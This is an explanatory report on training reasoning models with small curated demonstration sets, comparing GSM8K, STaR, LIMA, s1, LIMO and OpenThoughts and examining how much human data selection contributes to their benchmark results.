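# Small curated example sets for training reasoning models, and whether human data selection still matters

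## What a reasoning demonstration is, and which parts of it people still supply

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of words long, before it gives a final answer. Developers first pretrain a base model on an enormous body of text. The base model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it to work through problems, a stage called post-training that often relies on demonstrations. A demonstration is a worked example made up of a problem, a reasoning trace (the written intermediate steps, also called a chain of thought) and an answer.

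Early in 2025, two research groups found that about a thousand carefully chosen demonstrations could train an existing model to do competition-level mathematics. Models had written the reasoning traces in these demonstrations, and people had chosen which ones to keep, either directly or by designing a filter. Researchers have since argued about how much this selection contributed and whether people need to do it.

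### One problem, three kinds of training

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes a problem short enough to use as an example for every method. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and sixteen people share them equally. How many does each person eat? The trace is 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, 96 / 16 = 6, and the answer is 6.

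In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model to reproduce this text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Given the problem and the trace as far as "8 × 12 =", the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training step adjusts the model's parameters so that "96" becomes more probable, and does the same at every other position. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write the quantity to minimize as

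$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right], \qquad y = [r; a]$$

Here x is the problem, y is the target text (the trace r followed by the answer a), and π is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to each token. The trace is far longer than the answer, so it accounts for nearly all of the sum. No term depends on whether the arithmetic is right, so a model will learn to copy a bad trace as readily as a good one.

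The trace does improve accuracy, though. When Cobbe's group fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, it scored 5.2%, compared with 20.6% when it was trained to write out the steps.

Distillation uses the same formula, but a model writes the demonstration. A developer gives Beth's problem to a stronger model, the teacher, and fine-tunes a second model, the student, on what the teacher writes.

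Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't require a trace. The developer supplies the problem and the number 6. The model makes several attempts, and a short program extracts the final number from each. An attempt receives a reward of 1 if the number matches and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes developers repeating this cycle over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. Because the program checks only the final number, an attempt that added four batches to two dozen and got 6 would receive the full reward.

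### How the human share shrank

In 2021 people did most of the work. The cookie problem comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems with written solutions. Cobbe and colleagues hired freelancers to write the first thousand and then a data-labelling company to supply the rest. Other workers solved every problem again, and the team fixed or discarded any whose answers didn't match. In a second check on a smaller sample, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. GPT-3 already played a small part by generating seed questions that the writers could use, alter or ignore.

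This was slow, and 7,500 training problems were too few. The team judged that its largest model, with 175 billion parameters, would probably need at least a hundred times as much data to solve 80% of the test problems. A hundredfold increase would have meant about 750,000 solutions written by hand.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaced most human-written solutions with ones the model generated. The researchers started with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, a handful of worked examples to put in its prompt, and a large set of problems with answers but no solutions. The model attempted every problem. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on the traces that ended in the right answer, then ran the improved model over the problems again. For a problem the model had failed, they added the correct answer as a hint, asked for a trace leading to it, and deleted the hint from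 the training example.

This raised accuracy on GSM8K to 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for the same model fine-tuned on answers alone and 3.1% for the same model prompted with worked examples. All three scores are low, and the experiment did not include a model fine-tuned on GSM8K's human-written solutions, so it does not show that machine traces were better. The paper offers weak evidence for that from a test of common-sense questions, where crowdworkers were 74% more likely to prefer the model's explanations to human-written ones. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of getting good explanations from paid workers, which is itself a reason to use machines.

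The method was close to reinforcement learning, as they pointed out. The gradient (the direction in which training moves the parameters) for the expected number of correct answers is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

where the first factor is 1 if the model's answer ŷ equals the correct answer y and 0 otherwise. The zeros wipe out failed attempts, and that is exactly what discarding wrong traces does. The method also had a floor. The model has to get some problems right before there is anything to train on, and the older GPT-2 could not get started even on arithmetic.

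Writing the problems can also be automated. *TinyGSM* (2023) used GPT-3.5 to generate both word problems and their solutions, written as Python programs. Fine-tuning on this data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 44.6% to 68.2%.

Reasoning models began to appear in late 2024. According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were the first successful large-scale uses of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Unlike the three lines about Beth, their traces run to thousands of tokens in which the model tries an approach, checks a result, gives up and backtracks. In this report, "long reasoning" means traces of this kind. DeepSeek's staff still edited several thousand demonstrations to start R1's training, but once such a model existed, it could write traces for training others. Developers of reasoning models now typically either run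 large-scale reinforcement learning themselves or fine-tune on the output of a model that has already been through it.

### Four jobs

"Human-curated data" can therefore mean that a person wrote the problem, wrote the trace, read through a large pool of candidates and picked the examples, or set the rule by which a machine picked them. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) did the last of these in *LIMO*, where they ranked machine-written traces by length and by how often words like "check" and "perhaps" appeared.

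In the GSM8K project, people did the first two jobs for thousands of examples. In STaR, they wrote a few traces and set one rule, to keep any trace that reached the right answer. By 2025, hardly anyone working on long reasoning was writing traces by hand. People had still written many of the problems, but mostly years earlier, for school exams and competitions rather than for training models. The picking and the rule-setting remain in dispute. Here, "selection" means choosing which examples in a pool to train on, by either route. "Curation" also includes finding, filtering and editing the material.

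### Where "less is more" came from

The idea that a thousand examples might be enough began with chatbots. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 prompts and responses, and building the set involved all four jobs. The researchers wrote 200 prompts and answered them. They hand-picked 150 creative-writing prompts and replies from Reddit. For 400 exchanges from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, they mostly relied on rules, keeping the top answer only if it scored at least 10, was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, and did not use the first person. Another 200 examples were wikiHow articles, and 50 came from an existing instruction dataset.

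Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's response to GPT-4's, or called it a tie, 43% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. To explain this, the researchers proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style of answer to give. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to teach that style.

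They also ran an experiment close to the one that much of the later argument depends on. They trained one smaller model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. The model trained on filtered examples scored half a point higher on a six-point scale, while using up to sixteen times as much filtered data brought no improvement. This is real but limited evidence for selection, because ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness and several of the filters were meant to make answers sound like a helpful assistant's.

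Later evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on LIMA's thousand examples and, separately, on a thousand from GSM8K. The first version solved 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems and the second 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, comparing the two sets of answers side by side with LIMA's own judging prompt, preferred the LIMA-trained model's 84.4% of the time. A preference test of the kind that made LIMA famous would therefore not have revealed that model's lower accuracy. They also found that formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as they added thousands more.

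Lambert calls the hypothesis wrong. His main evidence is that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of style. He accepts a milder view, usually called elicitation, that post-training draws out ability already latent in the base model. But he expects this to hold only where post-training is light compared with what the leading laboratories now do.

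The best defence so far redefines the claim. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) ask how long a program has to be to reach a given score on a task when it can call on a pretrained model. Any training data, prompt or added parameters count towards the length. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that the program can be very short for many hard tasks. This held for school mathematics, where base models that scored below 30% unaided needed little help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) took the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. One of around 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones did not improve on that substantially. A little information is therefore enough for most of the performance, but the last few points may require far more, which fits what Raghavendra and colleagues had measured.

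A more recent paper, *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), reports that a minimal amount of fine-tuning, enough to teach the form of an answer, is sufficient preparation for reinforcement learning, which then improves the reasoning itself. The experiments used a single model with one billion parameters, so how far the result applies to larger models is a guess.

None of this settles the matter for long reasoning, because it isn't clear whether long reasoning is a skill or a manner of writing. Trying a second approach and checking the result looks like a skill, but it could also be a manner of writing that the base model was exposed to in pretraining and seldom uses. In that case, a thousand demonstrations might be enough to bring it out. The two projects of early 2025, s1 and LIMO, were based on this second possibility.

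### Keeping score

Most of the studies report pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. A problem solved in three of four attempts counts as 0.75, and the score is the average over all problems. Ye and colleagues made four attempts at each problem on tests with fewer than 50 problems and one attempt on larger tests.

Three tests come up often. AIME 2024 is a US mathematics competition with 30 problems, whose whole-number answers are easy to check. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between models is less than one problem. MATH500 has 500 competition problems that are easier on the whole. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with doctorates score 65% on it, and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%.

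Scores from early 2025 no longer show what the best models can do, but they are still useful for comparing two training sets on the same starting model. In the comparison that Ye and colleagues published, o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored 44.6% on AIME 2024, 85.5% on MATH500 and 73.3% on GPQA. By early 2026 the best models scored above 95% on mock AIME papers, and Artificial Analysis now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on GPQA Diamond. The best models are now tested on much harder problems. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts Anthropic's Opus 4.5 below 10% in early 2026 and its successor Fable 5 at 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for that model.

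### Two disputes

The first dispute is whether selection matters at all. If a thousand chosen demonstrations produce a strong model, the reason may be the selection, but it may equally be the teacher that wrote the traces, the starting model, or a pool so good that any thousand examples from it would have worked. Researchers can test whether selection mattered with a random control, in which they train the same model in the same way on the same number of examples drawn at random from the same pool, then compare the results. Surprisingly many claims about careful selection are made without this control.

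The second dispute, over whether people must do the choosing, arises only if the chosen set performs better. Even then, showing that selection matters does not show that people must do it, because the selector could be a person reading traces, a rule that a person wrote, or a model that scores the candidates with hardly any human guidance.

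## The case that careful selection is decisive: s1 and LIMO

Two teams made the case for careful selection within days of each other in early 2025. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 demonstrations. LIMO (Ye and colleagues) used 817 in its first version and 800 in its second. Both teams started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and neither used reinforcement learning.

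Both models made large gains on AIME 2024. The s1 model rose from 26.7% to 56.7%, and the second LIMO model rose from 16.5% to 63.3%. Both teams started from the same model, but their measurements of its score differ by ten points, so a difference of a few points between papers means little. Still, both trained models did better on this test than o1-preview.

### What the hypothesis claims

Ye and colleagues propose the Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis, which is that a model that learned a field's knowledge during pretraining can learn to reason well in that field from a few precisely designed demonstrations. They argue that the number needed depends on how complete the model's knowledge is and how well the demonstrations serve as "cognitive templates" for using it, rather than on how hard the task is.

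LIMO argues that both conditions became realistic only recently. First, developers began putting far more mathematics into pretraining. By the paper's figures, Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, and Llama 3 on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone. Second, models began producing longer reasoning, which gave them room to apply what they had learned. A model that has learned a theorem may never get to use it in a three-line answer, but in ten thousand tokens it can try the theorem, find that it fails and try another.

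*s1* proposes that the starting model can already reason because it was exposed to a great deal of reasoning among the trillions of tokens in its pretraining, and that fine-tuning "just activates" this ability. Muennighoff and colleagues describe the idea as similar to the superficial alignment hypothesis from LIMA.

Both papers make a claim about elicitation and a claim about selection, that the demonstrations have to be the right ones. The elicitation claim could be true even if the selection claim is false. Most of the impressive results in both papers support the elicitation claim, and only a few of the experiments test the selection claim.

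### How the s1 team got from 59,029 questions to 1,000

The s1 team collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half came from NuminaMath, a large public collection of mathematics problems, and the rest included science olympiads, standardized tests and past AIME papers. The team also made two small sets of its own, one of 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in statistics and one of 23 brain-teasers of the kind trading firms use in job interviews. Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking then wrote a trace and an answer for every question.

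The first two filters were basic cleanup. The first removed almost 5,000 questions for which calls to Gemini had failed, leaving 54,116. The second removed questions with text patterns that signal bad formatting, such as references to images that don't exist, which left 51,581.

The difficulty filter removed far more questions, leaving 24,496. Two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, attempted every question, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with the reference solutions. The team dropped any question that either model answered correctly. The larger model was also the one the team went on to train, so this filter removed the questions it could already answer.

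To get from there to 1,000, the team began with 384 demonstrations from sources it judged good enough to need no more filtering. These were questions from past AIME papers and from GPQA (outside the Diamond test set) that Gemini had answered correctly, and questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, that Gemini had answered correctly with a trace of more than 5,600 tokens.

A program drew the other 616 questions at random, favouring those with long traces on the assumption that harder problems take more thinking. Claude had already sorted the questions into subjects, such as geometry or combinatorics, using a classification from the American Mathematical Society. The program picked a subject at random, then drew one question from it, with each question half as likely to be drawn as the one with the next longer trace. It repeated this until the set was full. The finished set, s1K,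 covered 50 subjects, which means about twelve draws per subject, so the program took something close to the dozen longest traces in each.

Long traces often ended in wrong answers, though, and graders accepted only 53.6% of the final answers in s1K. Because the rule for the 384 required a correct answer, nearly all of the wrong ones must be among the other 616. If the two rounds of grading agree, only 152 of those 616 demonstrations, about a quarter, reached the correct answer. Such a low rate is to be expected when the rule favors the longest traces on questions that two models had already failed. "Quality" in this project therefore meant readable questions and a capable teacher, not correct solutions.

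### Testing the recipe

As controls, the s1 team trained the same starting model on four other sets: 1,000 questions drawn at random, 1,000 spread evenly over the subjects regardless of difficulty, the 1,000 with the longest traces, and the full set of about 59,000.

The brackets below give 95% confidence intervals for the difference from s1K. The team calculated them by resampling the test questions with replacement 10,000 times and recomputing the difference each time. An interval wholly below zero means the set did worse than s1K by more than chance variation in the test questions would explain.

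| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 [−26.7, −3.3] | 90.6 [−4.8, 0.0] | 52.0 [−12.6, 2.5] |
| 1,000 spread over subjects | 26.7 [−40.0, −10.0] | 91.2 [−4.0, 0.2] | 54.6 [−10.1, 5.1] |
| 1,000 longest traces | 33.3 [−36.7, 0.0] | 90.4 [−5.0, −0.2] | 59.6 [−5.1, 10.1] |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 [−13.3, 20.0] | 92.8 [−2.6, 2.2] | 58.1 [−6.6, 8.6] |
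| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |

(The s1K scores here are a little lower than the team's headline results, which used budget forcing, a way of making the model continue when it tries to stop.)

The AIME 2024 results are good evidence for selection, though 30 problems is a small test. The model trained on s1K solved 15 of them, compared with 11 for the model trained on random questions and 8 for the one trained on questions spread over subjects, which was no more than the starting model solved. Two of the three confidence intervals for the differences in score exclude zero, and the third ends at zero.

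The other two tests are much less informative. *s1* describes the random set as much worse on all the benchmarks, but on MATH500 the gap is 2.4 points and the interval reaches zero. On GPQA Diamond, zero is well inside all three intervals, and the set of longest traces scored two points higher than s1K. For science questions alone, these results give no reason to prefer the full recipe to the much simpler rule of taking the longest traces.

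The AIME gap may also partly reflect how much the training questions resembled the test, which the intervals can't show. s1K includes the 384 trusted demonstrations by design, while the three smaller comparison sets contain them only by chance. Those 384 include correctly solved questions from past AIME papers, which are about the closest thing to the AIME 2024 test that anyone could train on. Their influence would still be an effect of selection, but a less interesting one than the team's explanation, which is that s1K combines quality, difficulty and diversity. A set with the same 384 demonstrations and 616 random ones would have helped to separate the two explanations.

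Training on the whole pool was no worse than training on s1K, and it scored slightly higher on two of the three tests. But it took 394 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 7 for s1K. Selection therefore cut computing time by about 98% without raising the score. That helps a university group with few chips, but it doesn't show that a larger training set hurts, as some readers take "less is more" to mean.

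### Same questions, different teacher

Soon after the first release, the s1 team kept the same 1,000 questions but replaced Gemini's reasoning traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1. In the team's own tests, the resulting model, s1.1, matched the original on AIME 2024 (56.7%) but improved from 93.0% to 95.4% on MATH500 and from 59.6% to 63.6% on GPQA Diamond. On the first paper of AIME 2025, a newer test with 15 problems, it improved from 26.7% to 60.0%.

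OpenThoughts, an outside project that builds public datasets for training reasoning models, found a bigger difference when it tested both versions for *OpenThinker-32B* (2025). The original model scored 36.0% on AIME 2024, while s1.1 scored 64.7%. GPQA Diamond rose from 50.5% to 60.1%. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* explains that OpenThoughts did not use budget forcing, which probably accounts for part of the original model's low AIME score. However, the s1 team had measured 50.0% on AIME 2024 without budget forcing.

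Changing the teacher model moved the AIME 2024 score by 28.7 points in the OpenThoughts tests, about twice the 13.3-point gap between s1K and the random set in the s1 tests. This complicates the argument that careful selection is decisive, though the ratio is rough because the two gaps come from different evaluations.

s1.1 kept s1's questions but replaced Gemini's reasoning traces with R1's. The random sampling for s1 had favoured questions on which Gemini wrote at length, but s1.1 used whatever R1 produced for those questions, without further selection. If selection still helped s1.1, it can only have helped through the choice of questions.

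### How the LIMO team chose problems

Ye and colleagues put more effort into the reasoning traces, but they too started with a pool of problems. It contained tens of millions, drawn from NuminaMath, DeepScaleR (about 40,000 problems), AIME exams from before 2024, MATH, and Chinese exercises and exams from primary school to university.

They then looked for problems that were very hard but not impossible. They gave a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, four attempts at each problem and discarded any it solved. They gave 32 attempts at each remaining problem to a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning a Qwen model on R1's output. They kept the 2,125 problems that this model solved one to three times, a success rate between 3% and 9%.

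The upper limit keeps the problems hard, and the lower limit helps filter out those with wrong answer keys. Large collections contain such errors, and a problem that a strong model fails in all 32 attempts may have one. A single success shows that at least one line of reasoning leads to the listed answer.

The s1 team measured difficulty against the student model, while the LIMO team used a model that was already good at long reasoning, which is a much stricter test. One of the better open reasoning models of early 2025 would fail to solve each problem in LIMO's pool more than nine times in ten, so any 800 of them would have made an unusually hard training set.

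### Scoring a trace by its words

DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and the distilled model that had done the filtering wrote several solutions to each problem. All the LIMO authors then read through solutions together to work out what the good ones had in common. They concluded that in good solutions, the model worked through the steps at length, checked its results, considered several possibilities before choosing one, and gave more or less detail as each step required.

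Reading thousands of traces for these qualities would have taken a very long time, so the authors turned each one into something a program could count. Length stood for thoroughness. Words like "check" and "verify" stood for checking, words like "perhaps" and "might" for exploration, and connectives like "therefore" and "since" for the right level of detail. The total was a weighted sum:

$$S = 0.30\,L + 0.20\,V + 0.25\,T + 0.25\,C$$

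Here L is the length of the trace, and V, T and C are the frequencies of checking words, tentative words and connectives. The program divided each word count by the trace's length, so that a long trace wouldn't score higher on these three measures just because it contained more words.

Take this trace for the cookie problem, in which sixteen people share four batches of two dozen:

> Four batches of two dozen might be eight dozen. Let me check: two, four, six, eight. Since a dozen is twelve, there are 96 cookies altogether. Therefore each of the sixteen people eats 96 divided by sixteen, which is six.

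It has 40 words, with one checking word ("check"), one tentative word ("might") and two connectives ("since" and "therefore"). That is 2.5 checking words, 2.5 tentative words and 5 connectives per hundred words. A length and a frequency can't be added until they are on the same scale, so suppose that the program divides each measure by the highest value among the candidates, and that these highest values are 200 words for length and 5 per hundred for each type of word. (The scale is invented for this example, but the weights are LIMO's.) Then L = 0.2, V = 0.5, T = 0.5 and C = 1, and

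$$S = 0.30(0.2) + 0.20(0.5) + 0.25(0.5) + 0.25(1) = 0.535$$

Changing "might be" to "would be" doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it removes the trace's only tentative word and lowers its score to 0.41. Changing the last word from "six" to "seven" instead makes the answer wrong but leaves the score at 0.535. Ye and colleagues also filtered solutions for accuracy, so a wrong final answer should not have got through, but the score itself measures only how a trace sounds. It could still be a good guide if traces that sound careful usually are careful. The words may be signs of good reasoning without being what the student learns from.

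For each of the 2,125 problems, the program kept the solution with the highest score. It then ranked the problems by those scores and kept the top 800 as the dataset.

### What the LIMO team tested

The most direct test of selection held the problems fixed and varied the solutions. Ye and colleagues took 500 problems that each had several correct solutions, used the score to sort the solutions into five levels, and trained one model on each level. Accuracy on both AIME 2024 and MATH500 fell with each step down in level.

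Since the problems were identical and the answers all correct, something about the traces must have made the difference, but the test doesn't isolate which feature mattered. Length carries the most weight in the score, so the top level may have won because its traces were longer. Different models had also written the solutions, and if one of them tended to write in the style that scores well, the levels would differ in teacher as well as in style. The s1.1 result shows how large a difference the teacher can make. The experiment also had no group trained on randomly picked solutions, so it shows that the highest-scoring traces are better than the lowest-scoring ones, but not how much worse the results would be without scoring.

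A second experiment varied the problems. The team built three sets of 500, one from the easiest levels of MATH, one from its harder levels and one from past AIME papers, and had R1 write solutions for all three. Changing the problems alone raised the AIME 2024 score by 16 points, to 51.5% for the model trained on the AIME set. Here too, the hardest training problems were also the ones most like the test, which could explain the gain. But the model trained on AIME problems also scored 91.2% on MATH500 without having trained on any MATH problems, which partly answers this objection. That result fits the idea that hard problems teach something general, although MATH500 is easy enough that the starting model already scored 79.4%.

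The remaining experiments are about elicitation. The team trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design, on the same 800 demonstrations. It scored 9.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 63.3% for the newer model, and 30.4 points lower on MATH500. The main difference between the two models was that the newer one had been pretrained on better data, particularly mathematics and code. This strongly supports the claim that a model needs the knowledge before demonstrations can elicit it. It also limits how decisive selection can be, because the best demonstrations the team could find did very little for a model without that knowledge.

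Model size mattered in a similar way. After training on the same 800 demonstrations, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 2.5% on AIME 2024 and the 72-billion version scored 68.3%. On MATH500, the 72-billion version scored slightly lower than the 32-billion one (94.8% compared with 95.6%), probably because there was little left to gain.

The broad gains on other tests also fit the elicitation account. Training on 800 mathematics problems raised the model's score on GPQA Diamond from 48.0% to 70.7%. Those problems can't have taught it much biology or chemistry, so it more likely already knew the science and had learned to work on a question for longer.

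### Did the final ranking help?

The team's last experiment varied the number of demonstrations, taking the top 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 problems from the ranked pool. Training on 400 raised the AIME 2024 score from 16.5% to 57.5%. Training on 800 raised it to 63.3%, and another 400 added 0.9 points. Ye and colleagues interpret this as an early plateau and as a sign that quality matters more than quantity.

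But the best AIME score, 69.6%, came from the largest set, which had 2,000 of the pool's 2,125 problems. That was 6.3 points higher than the score of the model trained on the chosen 800, even though the larger set included more than a thousand demonstrations that the ranking had put below the cut. The gap is only about two AIME problems, and the two models scored almost the same on MATH500. It is hard to see any benefit in these results from leaving out the lower-ranked demonstrations, other than a shorter training run.

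The ranking might still be useful for someone who can use only 800 demonstrations. A random control drawn from the same 2,125 problems would have shown whether it is, but the paper doesn't include one. LIMO's evidence for selection therefore comes mostly from the earlier stages, where the team cut tens of millions of problems to about two thousand hard ones and kept the highest-scoring solution to each.

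### Two versions of LIMO

Much of the discussion of LIMO refers to its first version, from February 2025, which used 817 demonstrations and scored 57.1% on AIME 2024. Ye and colleagues released a second version, with 800 demonstrations and a rewritten paper, on 30 July 2025, according to the project's record. People who cite LIMO don't always say which version they mean, and the two differ on the point that matters here.

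People had a larger part in the first version. The candidate solutions included official ones where they existed, others written by human experts, and others generated by models. The team selected from these using rules and help from a language model. In the second version, three models wrote every candidate, and the team used the word-count formula to choose among them. Both versions describe all the authors examining solutions together to work out what a good one looks like.

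The score rose by 6.2 points as the human contribution shrank. The team changed several things at once, including the teacher models (QwQ-32B did not exist when the first version came out), so the gain does not show that human solutions had hurt the model's performance. The comparison does show that a small set can produce a strong model without any human-written traces, and the team apparently saw no reason to keep them.

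### The baseline that scored too low

LIMO's main claim is that training on 800 chosen demonstrations works better than training on 100,000 or more unchosen ones. Ye and colleagues support this by training the same starting model on two larger datasets for comparison.

One of LIMO's comparison sets was 100,000 random problems from NuminaMath. Training on it lowered the model's average over ten tests from 49.9% to 32.3%, while training on LIMO's own set raised it to 78.1%. The paper attributes the drop to uncurated reasoning chains. But NuminaMath's solutions are ordinary step-by-step ones, while LIMO's are long reasoning traces. The two sets therefore differ in both how carefully they were selected and the kind of trace they contain, and the kind of trace could easily account for the whole gap.

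The other dataset, OpenThoughts-114k, is a fairer comparison. It has 114,000 demonstrations in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, all with traces by R1. When the LIMO team trained a model on this data, it scored 50.2% on AIME 2024, 13 points below LIMO. But OpenThoughts had trained the same starting model on the same data and published much better results.

| Training data | Who ran the test | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
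|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-114k | Ye and colleagues | 50.2 | 80.6 | 42.9 |
| OpenThoughts-114k | OpenThoughts | 66.0 | 90.6 | 61.6 |
| LIMO, second version | Ye and colleagues | 63.3 | 95.6 | 70.7 |
| LIMO, first version | OpenThoughts | 56.7 | 86.6 | 58.1 |

The gaps between the first two rows are 15.8, 10.0 and 18.7 points. Some variation between evaluations of the same model is normal. In a later table, published with OpenThoughts' *OpenThinker2-32B*, the same OpenThoughts model scored 68.0% on AIME 2024, up from 66.0%, and s1.1 scored 59.3%, down from 64.7%. The 15.8-point gap is about three times that 5.4-point drop.

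Lenient marking by OpenThoughts doesn't seem to be the explanation. Both teams allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens and averaged results over repeated attempts at each AIME problem, four for the LIMO team and, according to Bespoke Labs, five for OpenThoughts. OpenThoughts scored the first LIMO model at 56.7% on AIME, close to the LIMO team's 57.1%, and at 86.6% on MATH500, below the 94.8% the LIMO team had reported.

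The LIMO team's baseline results also look odd. On GPQA Diamond, the baseline scored 5 points lower than the starting model did before training, even though the training data included science questions. On a test of elementary mathematics, its score fell from 56.7% to 39.0%. The most likely explanation is that something went wrong in training or scoring the model, perhaps because settings that suited 800 demonstrations didn't suit 114,000. The 13-point lead is therefore too unreliable to quote.

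If the OpenThoughts figures are right, the model trained on the larger dataset scored slightly higher than the second LIMO model on AIME 2024 and lower on the other two tests, though different people ran the tests. In the one table that measures both in the same way, the OpenThoughts model beat the first LIMO model on all five tests, by between 3.5 and 9.3 points. So the claim that 800 demonstrations beat 114,000 doesn't hold up well. The results do support the weaker claim that 800 demonstrations came close to 114,000 with a small fraction of the compute. Training the OpenThoughts model took 2,880 H100 hours.

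Even that weaker result mostly concerns elicitation. The OpenThoughts set was also filtered, since its makers started from 173,000 questions and discarded traces whose answers failed a check.

### Who made each decision

Both teams describe their data as carefully curated, which suggests that people picked the solutions by hand. The table shows who or what made the decision at each step.

| Project | Step | Who decided |
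|---|---|---|
| s1 | Choose 16 sources and write two new question sets | People |
| s1 | Write the traces | A model (Gemini, then R1 for s1.1) |
| s1 | Drop failed calls and bad formatting | Rules that people wrote |
| s1 | Drop questions that a Qwen model can solve | A rule that people wrote, applied to two models' attempts and a third model's grading |
| s1 | Take 384 from trusted sources | People chose the sources; a rule, with a model as grader, chose the questions |
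| s1 | Sort questions into subjects | A model, using a classification that people wrote |
| s1 | Draw the other 616 | A rule that people wrote, plus chance |
| LIMO | Choose the sources | People |
| LIMO | Keep problems solved in 1 to 3 of 32 attempts | A rule that people wrote, applied to a model's attempts |
| LIMO | Write the traces | Three models |
| LIMO | Decide what a good trace looks like | People, by reading solutions |
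| LIMO | Score the traces and keep the top 800 | A rule that people wrote |

For both s1 and LIMO, people chose the sources and wrote the selection rules, and programs and models applied them. Neither team describes anyone picking the final demonstrations one at a time. The biggest cuts came from testing which questions models failed. This step removed more than half of s1's remaining questions and reduced LIMO's pool from tens of millions to 2,125.

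Both pipelines still depend on human judgement, mostly in the choice of thresholds and weights. Someone decided that a MATH trace had to exceed 5,600 tokens, that a problem solved in three of 32 attempts was hard enough but one solved in four was not, and that a tentative word should count for more than a checking word. Neither paper reports how changing these numbers affects the final scores, so it is unclear which of them matter.

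LIMO comes closest to having people select traces by reading them. But the researchers applied what they learned from that reading to the dataset only as a length measure and three word counts, which a program could compute for many more traces without anyone reading them.

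## The case that the starting model and the teacher do the work

Two results from s1 and LIMO count against the importance of selecting examples. The s1 scores rose when R1 rewrote the traces for the same questions, and LIMO's 800 demonstrations improved an older Qwen model very little. Some researchers go further and argue that a good enough starting model is already capable of long reasoning, and that almost any small set of traces from a reasoning model will elicit it. If so, choosing the examples carefully adds little, and a developer who wants a better student should look for a better starting model or a better teacher.

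If the starting model and the teacher account for the results, experiments should show that a few dozen traces are enough and that it hardly matters whether the problems are hard or the answers right. They should also show that traces from a source that doesn't reason in the right way fail, however much care goes into them.

### Twenty traces

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) tested all of these predictions. The Nvidia-led team picked 50 problems at random from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, attempted each problem 512 times. For each problem, the team kept one solution that reached the right answer, aiming for a length of about 3,000 tokens.

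They used these traces to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B, the base version of the model that s1 and LIMO started from. They compared the result with Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics model more than twice the size that does not do long reasoning. Each model attempted 256 problems 64 times each. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of two US competitions, AIME and the Harvard-MIT tournament. The team reported pass@1 and a majority-vote score, which counts a problem as solved if the most common of the 64 answers is correct.

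The model fine-tuned on 20 traces scored 17.1% on pass@1, compared with 11.7% for the larger model, and 27.7% by majority vote, compared with 16.1%. With all 50 traces, it reached 19.3% on pass@1 and 33.6% by majority vote.

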